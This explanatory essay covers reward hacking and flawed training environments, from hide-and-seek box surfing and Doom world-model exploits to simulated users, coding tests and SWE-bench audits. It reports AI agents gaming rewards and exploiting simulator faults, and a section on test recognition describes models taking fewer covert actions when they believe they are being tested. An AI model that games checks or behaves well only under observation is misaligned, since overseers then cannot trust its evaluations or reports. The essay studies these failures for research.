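The hiders found that they could force a ramp out through the wall, beyond the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. Physics engines commonly let solid objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, and a strong enough push can sometimes carry one object through another. Locking a ramp at the edge of the play area and pushing it out of the world both keep the seekers from climbing into the shelter, so the visibility reward is the same for both. The seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

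The most famous error let seekers "surf" on boxes. They carried a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't move it this way, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. In the simulator, an agent's movement action applied a force to its body whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it dragged the box along.

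The seekers discovered box surfing after about 380 million episodes, when Baker and colleagues had already assumed that locking the ramps was the final strategy. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter. A test run of 100 million episodes would have revealed no problem with the simulator.

The experiment is well known for its six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, and the last two, surfing and the defence against it, depend on this error. The first four do not, so the experiment remains good evidence that a visibility reward can teach agents to build shelters. But a developer who corrected the movement force would have to expect the last two strategies to disappear. The reward curves would not have revealed the problem, because one team's loss is the other's gain whether or not the winning move is physically possible. OpenAI acknowledges that agents "quite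 often" exploit the environment or its physics engine in ways the builders did not intend.

Some surprising behaviours are not errors of this kind. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated humanoid that researchers trained to walk in as many different ways as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers expected that no gait could keep both feet off the ground throughout. When they removed the rule that ended an episode if the robot fell, it dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips. The rule had prevented this movement, but nothing in the account suggests that the movement broke the simulated physics.

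### Leaving the battlefield

In SMAC, a fault in the software connecting the agents to the game let them leave the field and hand their units over to StarCraft II's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw the rewards rising and assumed the agents were learning to fight. The team discovered the exploit only when they watched some battles.

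The developers wanted to reward winning, and the wins were real. But the policy being trained made only the first few decisions of each fight, so the wins reinforced walking off the field, which was far easier to learn than coordinating several units in combat.

The general lesson for designers is to check what controls the agent at every step. Logging the share of steps on which the policy's action took effect would have revealed the problem immediately, whereas the win rate looked better the sooner the agents left.

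### Fireballs that never formed

In the examples so far, people wrote the simulator's faulty rules. A simulator can also be a neural network, called a world model, trained to predict what the agent will observe next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside such a network and then moved it to the game the network imitated.

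The game was a scenario from the shooter Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The reward was the number of steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counted as solved if the agent survived more than 750 steps on average.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model proper, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, given the agent's action and a memory of earlier events. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, then learned to survive inside these predictions, without running the real game.

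In some early attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in Doom. The network had learned from random play how pictures tend to follow one another, and the controller steered it into situations that random play had rarely or never produced, where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

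To fix this, they made the model's predictions more random. At each step the network gives probabilities for several possible continuations, such as a monster shooting or not shooting, and the simulator draws one. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a 10 percent chance of a shot, the chance stays at 10 percent with τ = 1, but falls to about 1 percent with τ = 0.5 and to less than one in a billion with τ = 0.1. With τ = 1.15 it rises to about 13 percent.

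The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between games after the ± sign. Each real score comes from 100 games.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard averaged 820.

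*World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, reports that at the lowest temperature the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the agent did. Nearly every policy therefore earned about the same survival reward, roughly 2,100, and the trained agent did no better in the real game than random movement, even though survival is a sound reward for a game about dodging fireballs.

A designer who picked the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked the worst of the five agents. Across the five settings, the Pearson correlation between the two columns is −0.91. Kadian and colleagues used a slightly different measure, because they compared different models in one simulator, whereas here the simulator changes along with the agent. The correlation also rests on only five points. But the table clearly shows that a near-perfect score in a learned world can mean that the world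 no longer contains the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

Randomness helps because an exploit usually needs the network to respond in one exact way, and noisy predictions make that response unreliable. Too much randomness makes survival depend on luck. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find the best temperature, so this remedy still requires a real environment for testing.

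The model at 1.15 was still inaccurate and couldn't even keep the number of monsters right. But the agent transferred well to the setting it was meant for, because dodging depends on how fireballs move and hardly at all on how many monsters stand at the back of the room.

For harder games, *World Models* proposes repeatedly running the trained agent in the real game, adding its observations to the data, and retraining both the network and the agent. A trick such as extinguishing fireballs would fail in the real game, and the failures would become training data for the situations the network had got wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber did not need this step for Doom.

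### Judging videos that have no scene behind them

World models can generate realistic video of robots at work, and some also predict the robot's actions. Developers increasingly train these models further with rewards. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong in this training. In this study, the world model is the policy. It receives an instruction and generates a video of a robot carrying it out, and a second model scores the video.

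The scoring model has less information to work with than the reward in any of the simulators above. When the robot claw fooled its judges, the simulator still stored the true distance between claw and object. A generated video has no such underlying state, so if a blur covers the gripper when it should close on a cup, there is no record of whether the robot is holding the cup.

Li and colleagues trained world models using two general-purpose scoring models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards mostly moved up and down within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. When the researchers looked at individual videos, they found four ways in which a bad one could earn a decent score:

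- Blur, shadow or an obstacle hid a physical defect. One such video got 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.
- The robot barely moved, which left little to go wrong. An example got 2.76 out of 5 for matching its instruction.
- The model simplified the background. An example got 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality.
- The video seemed to follow the instruction but broke physical laws. An example got 3 out of 5 for physics.

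A still robot in front of a plain wall may well deserve a high score for visual quality, but it is a mistake to use that score in training as evidence that the robot did its job.

Their own scoring system begins by describing 32 frames of the video without knowing the instruction, so that it is less likely to see what it expects to see. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the two, goes back to doubtful frames and uses a program that tracks the movement of points across the video. Finally it grades the task (T), the physics (P) and the picture (V), and combines the grades as

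(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

If the evidence shows that the task failed, or if something essential can't be seen, the reward is zero whatever the formula gives. Without this rule, a sharp, physically plausible video of a robot doing nothing would score 0.3, because it has T = 0 and P = V = 1. The rule also removes the incentive to hide the gripper behind a blur.

A video that breaks the laws of physics can still earn a reward, though. The lowest grade for physics is 0.25, so a clear video in which the robot completes the task with major physical defects gets (0.70 + 0.05 + 0.10) × 0.625, or about 0.53, unless the system treats the defects as a task failure. A flawless video of a partly completed task has T = 0.45 and gets about 0.62. The formula therefore scores a physically impossible success below physically plausible partial work but above a physically plausible failure.

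Li and colleagues report better benchmark results for three open-source world models trained with this system, and fewer undeserved rewards. They developed it over 16 versions using the same 180 test videos, and they say that results on these videos can't show how well it works on other videos.

They treat reward hacking in this setting as a problem of reward design. That is reasonable when the reward trains the world model, because a better reward can train it to generate possible events. A better reward would not have helped the agent in Doom, whose reward was already right. The fault was in the network's predictions, which the agent's training could not correct.

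## Simulated drivers, users and tools that do not respond as real ones do

Suppose the designer has repaired the walls in the disc fight and now wants a disc to lure an enemy out of cover by moving briefly into view. To save computing time, the designer trains the discs against enemies that repeat their movements from earlier fights. An enemy that left its wall at step 40 of the original fight will leave at step 40 again, whether or not it sees a disc. A bonus for each enemy that leaves cover therefore gives the same reward to a disc that shows itself as to one that stays hidden.

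The simulator has walls, sight and movement, but no opponent that reacts. Yielding to another driver and asking a customer to clarify a request also depend on how the other party reacts. Developers often train driving systems and assistants in simulators where a recording, a simple rule or a neural network stands in for that party.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real driving, puts a driving policy in the place of one recorded driver. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner there with three kinds of traffic. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths exactly, even if the policy does something the original driver did not. Rule-based cars keep to their lanes but adjust their speed to the car in front. Learned cars follow a neural network trained on human driving.

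Suppose a recorded car merges onto the highway from a ramp at second 12, and the designer rewards the policy when that car finishes merging. The replayed car merges in every episode, so the reward is constant. If the designer instead rewards braking near a ramp, the policy can get the reward when nobody needs room. The policy can still learn to avoid the other car, because collisions reduce its reward, but it can't learn that its own driving affects the other driver. In dense traffic, no replayed driver will ever slow down to let the policy's car in.

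Rule-based cars usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which in its standard form sets a car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s\* the desired gap and a the maximum acceleration. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a desired speed of 20, a = 1.5 and s\* = 24.5 metres, it accelerates at about 0.9 metres per second squared when the next car is 80 metres ahead. It keeps accelerating while a car controlled by the policy waits on the ramp with its indicator on. If the policy's car pulls in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the first car brakes at about 3.0 metres per second squared.

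This traffic reacts only to a car that is already in its way. A policy trained in it could learn that waiting for someone to make room is useless and that pushing in works. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also warns that IDM's reactions can make the surrounding vehicles behave unnaturally.

The choice of traffic changes driving scores considerably. *CaRL* (2025) compares driving policies on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios using the simulator's closed-loop score, which is out of 100. A controller that follows the original human driver's path scored 93.5 in replayed traffic and 80.3 among IDM cars. The path was the same in both cases, but the human had chosen it in response to cars that IDM then moved elsewhere.

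Planners that imitate human drivers scored between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic, but had trouble adapting to cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). CaRL's policy, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM cars.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with learned ones that can change lanes, cut in and steer slightly aside to avoid a conflict. The table gives closed-loop scores on a random set of scenarios and a hard one. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner, and PlanTF is a neural network that imitates human driving.

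| Driver | Random set, IDM cars | Random set, learned cars | Hard set, IDM cars | Hard set, learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 15 points when the other cars follow IDM but loses to it by 6 when a learned model drives them, so a designer's choice of planner would depend on the simulated traffic.

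The learned cars are probably closer to real traffic, but we can't tell from the scores alone. Because these cars imitate recorded drivers, they tend to stay near the recorded situation, which favours the recorded path and any planner that follows a similar one. Someone would have to compare both rankings with results on real roads to find out which is right, as Kadian and colleagues did for indoor robots.

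### Driving against copies of oneself

In self-play, every car in the simulator follows the policy being trained. If a car pulls out too early, the others brake or crash, so yielding and merging have consequences even without recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) cites the Gigaflow system (2025) as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies, but warns that such policies can diverge from human behaviour and so fail to coordinate with people.

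Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. Each gets a reward of 1 if one waits and the other goes, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go. In self-play, the rules "the car on the left waits" and "the car on the right waits" both earn 1 every time, so training may settle on either. If it settles on the first and people use the second, both cars will wait when the policy's car is on the left, and both will go when it is on the right. If the two positions are equally likely, the policy averages −5 with people. The training reward doesn't reflect this problem, because the policy's rule always works in self-play.

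Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving to fix this. The reward asks only that cars reach their goals safely, and a second training objective pulls the policy towards the human examples. In simplified form, training maximises

J(π) − λD(π)

where J is the expected reward, D measures how far the policy departs from the human examples, and λ sets the weight. The two conventions at the gap have the same J, so even a small λ is enough to tip the choice towards the one people use.

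That may be why the method needs so little data. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of human driving, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods, and finished training in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They report that the policies coordinate with human trajectories left out of training. Because recorded trajectories can't react, this tests whether the policies fit in with people, but not how people would respond to them. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model of human driving to provide an extra reward for human-like behaviour during self-play.

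Self-play also leaves out rules that serve a purpose outside the simulated traffic. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of a real city where they hope to deploy them. The policies did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks, which Sisask and colleagues attributed to failures including reward hacking at traffic lights and no incentive to stop at stop signs.

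Training among other cars can teach a policy to slow down for crossing traffic, but not to come to a full stop at an empty junction. The simulator can represent a full stop, so the designer can add a reward for it. However, adding a reward would not make a replayed driver open a gap.

### Tools simulated by language models

A language-model agent in customer service also acts in an environment. It talks to a user and calls tools, which are functions such as "cancel this order". Building working versions of thousands of tools is expensive, so developers often have another language model make up the tools' replies.

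The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats simulated tools and simulated users as the same kind of object, a "text world model". Like the learned Doom game, a text world model predicts the result of an action and can be wrong. Its predictions are text, such as a web page, a program's output or a person's answer.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can accurately simulate a tool. The model receives the complete stored data before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's program code, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers run the code and check whether both predictions match its results exactly. The 400 test cases come from 167 environments, such as a fund management system and a service that checks login codes.

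Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the final data right in 32.5 to 42.3 percent of cases overall. They were right at least 99 percent of the time when the tool call changed no data, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it did. Letting the models reason before answering raised the lowest score on calls that changed data from 10 to 19 percent, but the highest was still only 25 percent.

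A larger set has 100 cases for each number of changes. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Changes to the data | Reply exactly right (%) | Data exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69 | 98–100 |
| 1 | 27–95 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 33–93 | 22–39 |
| 3 | 24–100 | 0–30 |
| 5 | 27–87 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 11–89 | 6–24 |
| 12 | 23–56 | 0–10 |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. The models did better again at seven changes, and Liu and colleagues found that the large cases the models got right in the original test set were mostly repetitive, such as blocking out a run of consecutive dates. A call that checks a login code changes only five values, but they are in three different places and each follows from a different part of the code.

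Some of the failures are unfair to count against the models. One of those five values is the exact time of the call, which no model can infer from the code. Values that cannot be inferred appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures on cases with three or more changes. Even if all of those failures were counted as correct, GPT-5.4 would be right in at most 42 percent of these cases in the original test set.

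Other errors would directly damage training. The real tool accepted a call that submitted three wildlife sightings, but four models simulating it rejected the call for invented reasons. One rejection cited duplicate sightings less than a minute apart, when they were more than 11 days apart, and the others cited invalid latitudes, when the latitudes were valid. An agent training against these models would make a correct call and have it rejected.

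The models also tended to leave out new records that a call creates as a side effect. When they failed on cases with three or more changes, they missed such additions 68 to 79 percent of the time. A designer might want an agent to check the log after returning equipment, but if the simulator never writes the log entry, a reward for finding it is always zero, like the healing bonus.

When the simulator stores wrong data, its reply is often still perfect. In cases with three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the exact reply in all 100 and the correct data in none. For example, the agent sees "order cancelled" while the simulator still stores an open order. A reward based on the reply then credits a cancellation that has not happened, and a reward based on the data gives the agent no credit for a correct action.

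Liu and colleagues measured these errors one call at a time, always starting from correct data. In a long conversation, a simulator that continues from its own predictions can build on its mistakes. A simulator that is right on 99 percent of calls gets through 30 calls without an error only about 74 percent of the time.

If a designer has the tool's code, as the models did in this test, running it is the obvious choice. A language model is useful as a simulator mainly when that code doesn't exist.

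### Training with replayed users

Imperfect simulated tools can still be good enough for training. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with more than 5,000 simulated tools. Their simulator replays a tool's recorded reply when it has one, and otherwise a language model writes the reply. The reward comes from a second model, which judges each turn against a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

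The agent scored 8 points higher than the same model after supervised training alone on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 10 and 12 points higher on two other tests of tool use. These gains show that an agent can learn useful things from simulated tools, but we can't tell from them how much better it would have done if it had trained with real ones.

The users in *CM2* have the same limitation as replayed traffic. Their messages come from a reference dialogue in a fixed order. If the agent meets the essential requirements of a turn, it receives the next recorded message. Otherwise the episode ends, because the next message might no longer make sense.

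Suppose a recorded customer writes "Book me a table for Friday" and then "Thanks, now a taxi". An agent that asks "For how many people?" won't get an answer. The checklist can award a point for asking, but the agent can't learn to use the answer. If the original assistant had asked the same question, the recording would contain the answer, and the customer would give it even if the agent asked something else.

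### Learning the habits of one simulated user

A language model playing the user responds to questions, but it has habits that an agent can learn to exploit. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LOGIGEN* while training agents for tasks such as booking business travel. A real database stores the state and enforces the company's rules. The agent succeeds if the final database matches a target, so it can't earn that reward just by sounding helpful.

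In the experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once with the user's temperature at 0.1, which made it predictable, and once at 1.0. The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward and improved faster.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at temperature 0.1 rose until around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The score of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other agent's. The agent trained at 0.1 showed no decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the user in testing as well as in training.

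The researchers call this "user simulator hacking". They think the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek. That would explain the results, but part of the higher training reward may be because a predictable user is easier to serve. The later decline with GPT-4.1 is better evidence of overfitting, but GPT-4.1 was also a simulated user, so we don't know how either agent would have done with people.

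The main results in *LOGIGEN* have the same limitation. Its best agent completed 79.5 percent of the tasks on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7 percent for the original Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and this test. The training temperature of 1.0 should have helped prevent overfitting to that user, but this test can't confirm that it did, because the overfitted agent also looked fine when tested with its training user.

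### Users who always cooperate

Simulated users also tend to be too easy for agents to deal with. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) attributes this to the use of language models trained as assistants, which are unusually cooperative and not very diverse. The paper cites an experiment by Naous and colleagues, who trained a model to write the user's side of a conversation more realistically. Agents did significantly worse with that model than with ordinary simulated users. Other studies it cites compare simulated users with people by how they behave, how well the conversations turn out and which assistants they rank highest.

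A cooperative user can make asking for clarification look like a waste of time. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, a question costs c, and an agent that doesn't ask guesses the missing detail correctly with probability p. Asking pays if

c < 1 − p

If the simulated user gives every detail in the first message, the agent's probability p of guessing correctly without asking is 1, and training teaches it never to ask. With a real customer who forgets to mention the date, p might be 0.4. If success is worth 1 and a question reduces the reward by 0.05, an agent that has learned not to ask gets 0.55 less on average than one that asks. A bonus for questions would not fix this, because the agent could get it by asking for details it already has.

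Requests for confirmation have a similar problem. An agent may have to get a "yes" before it cancels a booking. If the simulated user always agrees, an agent that acts on the answer gets the same reward as one that asks and then cancels regardless. The designer can reward the agent for asking, but has no episodes in which to reward it for respecting a "no".

The same is true of standing firm. If an agent correctly refuses a refund and the user accepts at once, the predicate "does not give in under pressure" is 1 in every such episode, even though the user applied no pressure.

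Refusals can also be invisible to a reward that measures progress. *LOGIGEN* scores progress towards the target database as

P = 1 − min(D, D₀)/(D₀ + ε)

where D is the number of differences that remain, D₀ the number at the start and ε a tiny constant. If the agent should refuse the request and change nothing, D₀ is zero. P is then 1 throughout, even if the agent gives in and changes the database. A separate check at the end of the episode would still catch the change. But neither measure can distinguish an agent that explains its refusal from one that does nothing at all.

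Sharma and colleagues measured how much a difficult user affects an agent's performance. Their system, StressSim, searches for ways a user could talk that make the agent fail while still pursuing the original goal. The user might hold back a detail until later or press the agent on unresolved points. Language-model judges check that the user eventually gives all the necessary information and behaves plausibly.

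The reported metric is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of four attempts. This measure is so strict that an agent succeeding in four of five attempts scores only 0.2, because just one of the five possible groups of four attempts contains no failure.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on retail tasks fell from 0.320 with the standard user to 0.100 with StressSim. Its success rate on single attempts fell proportionally less, from 59 to 38 percent. The model did slightly better on retail tasks with hand-written emotional users than with the standard user, so not every kind of difficulty hurt performance.

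These figures come from a search for the worst plausible user, so they have little bearing on the average customer. But they show that success with a cooperative user is weak evidence of success with a difficult one. A designer can add some of the missing reactions to the simulated user, as *LOGIGEN* does by including stubborn and mistaken customers in some tasks.

### When the model recognises the simulation

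A simulated user may write too neatly or complain about a company that does not exist. A language model can conclude from such cues that it is in a test. This is a particular problem if the designer wants to reward good conduct, such as refusing to leak customer records.

If every training episode is recognisably a simulation, a policy that never leaks records behaves the same in training as one that leaks them only when the situation looks real. The two therefore earn the same reward under any reward function, and which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises.

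If a policy that never leaks and a policy that leaks only in episodes that look real earn the same reward, training gives the model no incentive to adopt the second. But if a fraction q of the training episodes look real, and a leak in them goes undetected and adds b to the reward, the second policy earns qb more on average. Adding a few convincing episodes without reliable detection could therefore be worse than adding none.

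Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline and 50 percent for chance. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it then behaves differently.

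In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it didn't. Some of the measured improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising that they are being tested.

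An agent's behaviour can depend on the simulation even if the agent has no idea of a test. The agent in *LOGIGEN* did well with the user it had trained with and worse with another, perhaps only because the two users phrased things differently. However, this was a drop in skill rather than in good conduct.

Rewarding good conduct in obvious simulations may teach a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers could check it by training one copy of a model in obvious simulations and another in convincing ones, then comparing the two in situations that neither can identify as a test. None of these studies made that comparison.

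## Coding tasks and tests that cannot register the work being rewarded

A language model learning to program can practise in an unusually faithful simulator, because the training environment runs real software. The developer copies a project's code repository into a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. The model gets a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and can read files, edit them and run commands. When it submits its changes, the environment runs a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

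Open-source projects are a convenient source of such tasks. Programmers propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which its maintainers review before merging them into the shared code. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, turns old pull requests into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the reported problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass before and after the fix, so they detect damage to other features. The model sees the problem description and the code, but not the tests.

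Companies train models on similar work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists creating pull requests and reviewing code among the real-world tasks used to train that model.

### What a test can represent

Suppose the tests run a program f on inputs x₁ to xₙ and expect the outputs y₁ to yₙ. The reward is

R(f) = [f(x₁) = y₁] × [f(x₂) = y₂] × … × [f(xₙ) = yₙ]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Any two programs that give the same outputs on these n inputs earn the same reward.

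For example, a model might be asked to write a function that heals a disc by 10 points, up to a maximum of 100. If the tests check only that 50 becomes 60 and 80 becomes 90, a function without the maximum passes, although it would take a disc from 95 to 105. The developer can fix this by adding a test for 95. But testing more inputs will not distinguish a clear three-line function from a tangled 200-line one that computes the same thing.

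For readable code, the five-question check shows that the environment lacks consequences after the task ends. The state is there, because the sandbox stores every line the model writes. The model can also write clearly and see how the rest of the project looks. Tangled code can slow the model down within a long task, but the episode ends when the tests run, so nobody has to understand or change the code afterward.

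This fault is milder than the missing heal on the open square, because a reward function could score style from the code itself. Maintainability is harder to score because it depends on how much trouble later programmers have with the code, and the environment doesn't include them.

### What maintainers reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compares test results with human review. The researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of runs (±19 points). The researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

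Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four usable. With so few cases, the true merge rate among passing pull requests could be as high as 60 percent. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

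METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study that avoids some of these problems. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. The pull requests covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened by hand. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68 percent of them.

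To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent approval scores 50. The scores based on maintainer approval were still 24 points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Maintainers rejected some of the code because it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. They also rejected code because it broke something else or didn't solve the problem, and better tests could have caught those faults. So the gap between tests and review comes partly from qualities that tests can't represent and partly from inputs that nobody tested.

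The study gave the models only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage because human programmers normally revise a pull request after feedback. But the maintainers did not count missing tests against the models, which helped them. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

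Neither study establishes that training with tests as the reward caused the gap, because both looked at finished models and neither varied the reward. METR raises the possibility that such training makes models better at whatever a program can check. But code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these models can improve at something that tests ignore. The argument from the formula is firmer. If passing the tests is the whole reward, then the reward does not favor the version a maintainer would merge.

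### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail code that does everything the task asked for. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. The company had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, picking those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent:

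- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details that the task left open. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. In one case, the original pull request had fixed three problems and the task described only one of them.
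- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

The audit concentrated on tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover every task.

METR used a different method and reached a much lower figure. Its maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the maintainers judged particular pull requests, which may have been wrong even where the tests were faulty, while the engineers asked whether the tests would reject a correct solution.

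OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of these as broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and classed 249 as broken (34.1 percent). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both would have missed any faults there.

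Some of the faulty tests made a task easier because they checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Such weak tests were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark according to the agents' review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 percent are sound, so at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the leading model passed. Weak tests can explain up to 4.1 points of this. In the remaining cases, the model passed despite overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, perhaps by inferring the project's conventions, guessing or remembering the original solution.

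Both audits examined benchmarks, which are used to measure models rather than train them, so they don't show how many of any company's training tasks are flawed. But a developer who makes training tasks from old pull requests should expect the same kinds of fault. The original programmers wrote their tests to check one change and could discuss anything unclear with colleagues. A training set may also be far too large for five or six engineers to review every task.

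In training, a flawed task can make a model less likely to produce correct solutions, in addition to scoring them wrongly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the task with the unstated function name. All eight fix the problem, but only one uses the right name, by chance. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Under GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt with its group, the lucky attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. The update makes the seven other correct solutions less likely. If none of the eight uses the right name, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

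A model can do better on such tasks if it remembers the project's later history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced it. Rewarding a model for passing these tests would train it to recall the original change, which wouldn't help a programmer with a problem nobody has solved yet.

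### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

The faults in these benchmarks were accidental, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced faults deliberately in *ImpossibleBench* to see what models do when a correct solution cannot pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

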